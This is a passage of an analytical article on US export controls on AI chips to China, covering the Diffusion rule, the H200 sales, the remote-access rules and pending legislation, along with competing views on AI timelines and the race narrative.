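Congress has not created the programme. President Trump's executive order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI. Helberg is now the State Department's top economic official. The administration has put more effort into exporting American AI than into a crash programme.

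### The Diffusion rule and its quotas

The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 came closer than any other decision to writing a time horizon into chip policy. The rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office, divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them. Most other countries got quotas for 2025 to 2027.

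Over those three years, each of these countries could import processing power equal to about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count toward that limit, and a company that passed a security review could buy up to 320,000 over two years. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the largest American training cluster of that period at about 100,000 chips. Without a company that had passed the review, a country such as India or Saudi Arabia could not have built a cluster of that size by the end of 2027.

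The quotas ended in the year when Aschenbrenner had predicted AI would be able to do any remote job. The match suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, because a quota measured in processing power soon goes out of date and needs an end date anyway. The Associated Press reported at the time that officials gave the size of the American lead as their reason, saying they had to act quickly to preserve an advantage of six to 18 months.

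The quotas, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world, never took effect. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters then spent 18 months unsure which parts still applied. In November 2026 BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the controls on model weights. It also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there might be diverted to China.

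### The H200 sales

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China and would pay the US government 25% of the proceeds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the announcement came after his October summit with Xi Jinping, where they had discussed chip purchases. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

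Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the idea of imminent general AI had been "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Krishnan's view supports Sacks's argument, because selling chips for market share is safe only if nothing decisive will happen while the buyer is using them. But nobody has shown that Trump shared Krishnan's forecast or acted on it, and the summit and the 25% payment are enough to explain the decision.

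The decision also brought back something like the sliding scale. Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, stayed off limits, so China could buy chips one generation behind. When Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is on sale, the H200 will be two generations behind, about the margin Sullivan had rejected.

American approvals of Nvidia H200 exports to China led to few sales at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July 2026 he told a congressional committee that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He gave the committee no number, describing the amount for the mainland and Hong Kong together as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s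 H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

Beijing had been holding back Nvidia's H200 chips, but in August it let in the first ones for ByteDance and Tencent, approving imports case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company was understood to have US permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By then, Chinese chips were taking over the domestic market.

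In November Nvidia said it had stopped selling AI chips to China, and it has left these sales out of its forecasts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The sales have not resumed.

### Rented chips and the defence bill

In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, meaning the use of rented chips located elsewhere. The House passed it in January 2026. In June two other House members proposed a weaker measure that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Lawler's bill was still pending in the Senate in November, when BIS issued its own rule covering much of the same activity.

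The November rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, according to Morrison Foerster, so operators can't get around the rule by spreading the work over several sites.

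The rule's stated reason, to stop companies from getting around existing limits, would apply whenever decisive AI arrived. The timing had more to do with politics. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, although BIS normally writes its own rules. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling investigation. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

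Congress is now trying to put the limits into law. In July, Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act and two other bills to the final version. None of the three bills is law yet.

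- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block other licences.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips after export.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

Of these, the 18-month ban comes closest to a deadline. If Trump signs the bill by the end of December, the ban will last until at least the middle of 2028. Chips take one or two years to affect models, so the ban would still matter if a decisive capability arrived before mid-2029. The reporting doesn't connect the 18 months to a forecast, and the negotiators may simply have chosen a length they could agree on. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests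 that Trump may have to bargain. If the bill passes, later presidents will find the controls harder to undo than the Diffusion rule, which Trump's officials dropped with an announcement.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

In late 2024, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment sorted the debate over exports into three strategies after dozens of interviews with companies, officials and researchers. He calls these categories crude, and some people support one strategy for chips and another for software.

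| Strategy | Who should get advanced American AI | Usual view of timing | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A small club of allies | Breakthroughs within a few years, perhaps suddenly | Aschenbrenner, many national security officials |
| Diffusion | As many countries as possible | Gradual spread over decades | Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, chipmakers |
| Leverage | Countries that accept American conditions | No single view | Some AI safety researchers, traditional diplomats |

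Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough in 2027 has reason to try anything that holds a rival back, even briefly, but a delay of a year or two has little value to someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. That person also worries about the foreign customers that American companies would lose during the delay.

People who expect general AI to arrive late still want to act soon. Supporters of diffusion think the United States has a short time to sell its chips and cloud services abroad before China can offer its own, because customers rarely switch once they have chosen. Supporters of leverage want to bargain now for the same reason. All three groups therefore see a deadline, but they disagree about whether it is the arrival of general AI or the point when Huawei has chips to export.

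The forecasts also don't explain everyone's position. Nvidia would want to sell to China whatever it believed about 2028. Actual policies mix the strategies. The Diffusion rule used quotas for control and gained leverage by letting companies get more chips if they accepted security conditions. Trump's H200 decision combined diffusion with a 25% charge.

### Do controls backfire over ten years?

The best argument against chip controls is that they work at first but eventually strengthen China's chip industry. Without American chips, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei and its competitors, whose products they would otherwise avoid. Those sales pay for better chips, and engineers who write software for Huawei's hardware make it easier for the next company to switch. After ten years, China would have a complete industry of its own and could sell to the rest of the world, while American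 companies would have lost the income from their second-largest potential market. Winter-Levy describes two precedents that supporters of this view cite. American limits on exports of commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow, and Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution mainly cost British manufacturers sales.

Defenders of controls reply that Beijing had made the chip industry a priority before the controls of 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and included chips in Made in China 2025 a year later. The industry also remains far behind, with Huawei making less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

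The H200 sales were an accidental test of this argument. If Chinese companies build their own chips only because they can't buy American ones, offering them American chips should have slowed the effort. Instead, Beijing limited imports and kept the market for domestic producers. That counts against Sacks's hope of keeping China dependent. But it doesn't prove that the controls had no effect, because Beijing may have decided to do without American chips only after Washington cut it off. In that case, loosening the controls now would not undo the harm.

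How soon export controls would backfire depends on how many chip purchases they block and how much they speed up China's own production. Suppose that without controls, China would buy 3 million H100-equivalents from abroad in 2026 and 50% more each year after that. Suppose also that controls would stop these purchases but bring forward China's own production, which doubles annually, by one or two years. The table shows the first year in which controls would leave China with more new computing power than it would have had otherwise.

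| China's own production in 2026, with controls | Controls speed it up by one year | Controls speed it up by two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100-equivalents | 2033 | 2031 |
| 250,000 H100-equivalents | 2038 | 2036 |

The first row is close to Huawei's output this year, including chips with foreign memory, and reaches 16 million in 2030, within Epoch AI's most optimistic range. The second reaches 1 million in 2028, about what Epoch AI expects from Chinese memory alone. In all four cases, controls reduce China's supply in 2028. By 2035, they have backfired only in the first row. China's total stock of chips would recover later than these dates, because China would first have to make up for the years of reduced supply. The assumption that Chinese production keeps doubling for a decade also favors the argument that controls backfire.

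Barath Harithas, writing for CSIS, takes nearly the opposite view of the timing. He thinks controls may do little in the near term, because China needs only one laboratory with a large enough cluster and can assemble it from smuggled chips, weaker American chips made for the Chinese market and domestic ones. He expects the controls to start constraining China around 2030, when training a single frontier model may take millions of chips and "cobbled-together strategies collapse under their own weight". He therefore wants the government to judge controls over both periods, and warns against celebrating early.

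Harithas's near-term estimate was probably too high. He expected China to have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, including 1.9 million that Huawei would make in 2024 and 2025. If Huawei made 800,000 in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, it would have needed to make 1.1 million in 2024 to reach his figure. His long-term argument depends on whether training runs keep growing faster than Chinese chip production. If they do, China falls further behind even as its industry expands. If they level off, a larger Chinese industry could supply all the chips a frontier laboratory needs. China became the leading maker of electric cars without mastering petrol engines, and Harithas warns that it might similarly bypass the current contest with a different kind of chip or with methods that need less computing power.

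### How the race story reached Washington

Transformer traces American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its plan to lead in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used that fear to seek public money and oppose restrictions. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI should therefore get billions in public funding. An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

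People have since used the story of an AI race with China to argue for opposing policies. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner used it to argue for export controls. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund of more than $1.5 billion that bets on energy, chips and data centres. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing, warned in 2024 that the bill would let China take the lead. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sells data and software to the military, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, to support requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules.

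Some of these people have money at stake on both sides of their own argument. According to Faisal, Banks accused Nvidia at the Senate hearing on 3 December of spending $5 million to lobby against an earlier bill of his and then supporting the new one.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge and worked on the research behind the article, calls the story of a race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it began without good evidence that China was racing towards general AI, and could become true if it pushes both governments to act as if it were. The first claim is well supported. The Chinese government left general AI out of its AI Plus policy and has made no concerted effort to gather computing power for it. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

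Harithas replies that China is pooling its chips through a national computing network, and suggests that large clusters could be hidden inside aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams. The network's target for 2025, 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations per second), was about a thirtieth of what he estimates five American companies had in 2024. He responds that the target may be a deliberate distraction. That is possible, but if low figures are treated as a sign of concealment, they can never show that China is not racing.

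A more persuasive reply is that Beijing's intentions matter less than Ó hÉigeartaigh implies. Chinese models are months behind American ones whether or not the government wants general AI, and a model that can break into networks is dangerous even if its makers cared only about selling subscriptions. China also announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI. The rivalry was therefore real, but many Americans assumed that China had the same goal as they did.

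There is only anecdotal evidence that talk of an AI race is creating one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when Washington published the AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it harder to argue for safety measures in China. Talk of a race had not ruled out cooperation by the spring of 2026, when Transformer reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI.

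Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also paid for work at two of the think tanks the article credits with shaping Biden's policy, so the article criticises some of its own funder's grants.

### Policies for 2028 and for 2035

A government does not have to know the decisive year to choose well, because some measures help in either case:

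| Measure | If the decisive year is 2028 | If it is 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting American models from theft | Keeps a lead of months from disappearing | Still needed for each new model |
| Tracking chips and stopping smuggling | Takes effect in time | Makes later controls enforceable |
| Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | Too late to affect models | In time, if allies join |
| Skilled immigration, research funding, faster permits | Small effect | Large effect |
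| Ban on selling advanced chips to China | Reduces China's supply when it matters | May have backfired |
| Selling chips to keep China dependent | Strengthens China at the decisive time | Works only if Beijing keeps buying |
| Crash programme to build general AI | Makes sense only if being first is decisive and safe | Starts a dangerous race years early |

The first four measures are worth taking under either date. The domestic reforms have the widest support. Winter-Levy found that nearly all analysts and companies in the three groups endorsed them, along with more education in science and engineering. A foreign researcher who arrives in 2027 could contribute before 2028, but a student who starts university that year could not. Of the four, equipment controls cost allies the most, because ASML expects to earn about 20% of its revenue this year from China.

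Each of the last three measures depends on a prediction about timing. The crash programme is the riskiest because the alarm it causes in Beijing is hard to undo, and the fear of being too late makes it harder to stop for safety. Selling chips in quantity is also hard to reverse, since the buyer keeps them. A ban on sales is the easiest to correct. Congress could reconsider an 18-month ban in 2028, when it will know whether general AI has arrived and how many chips China is making.
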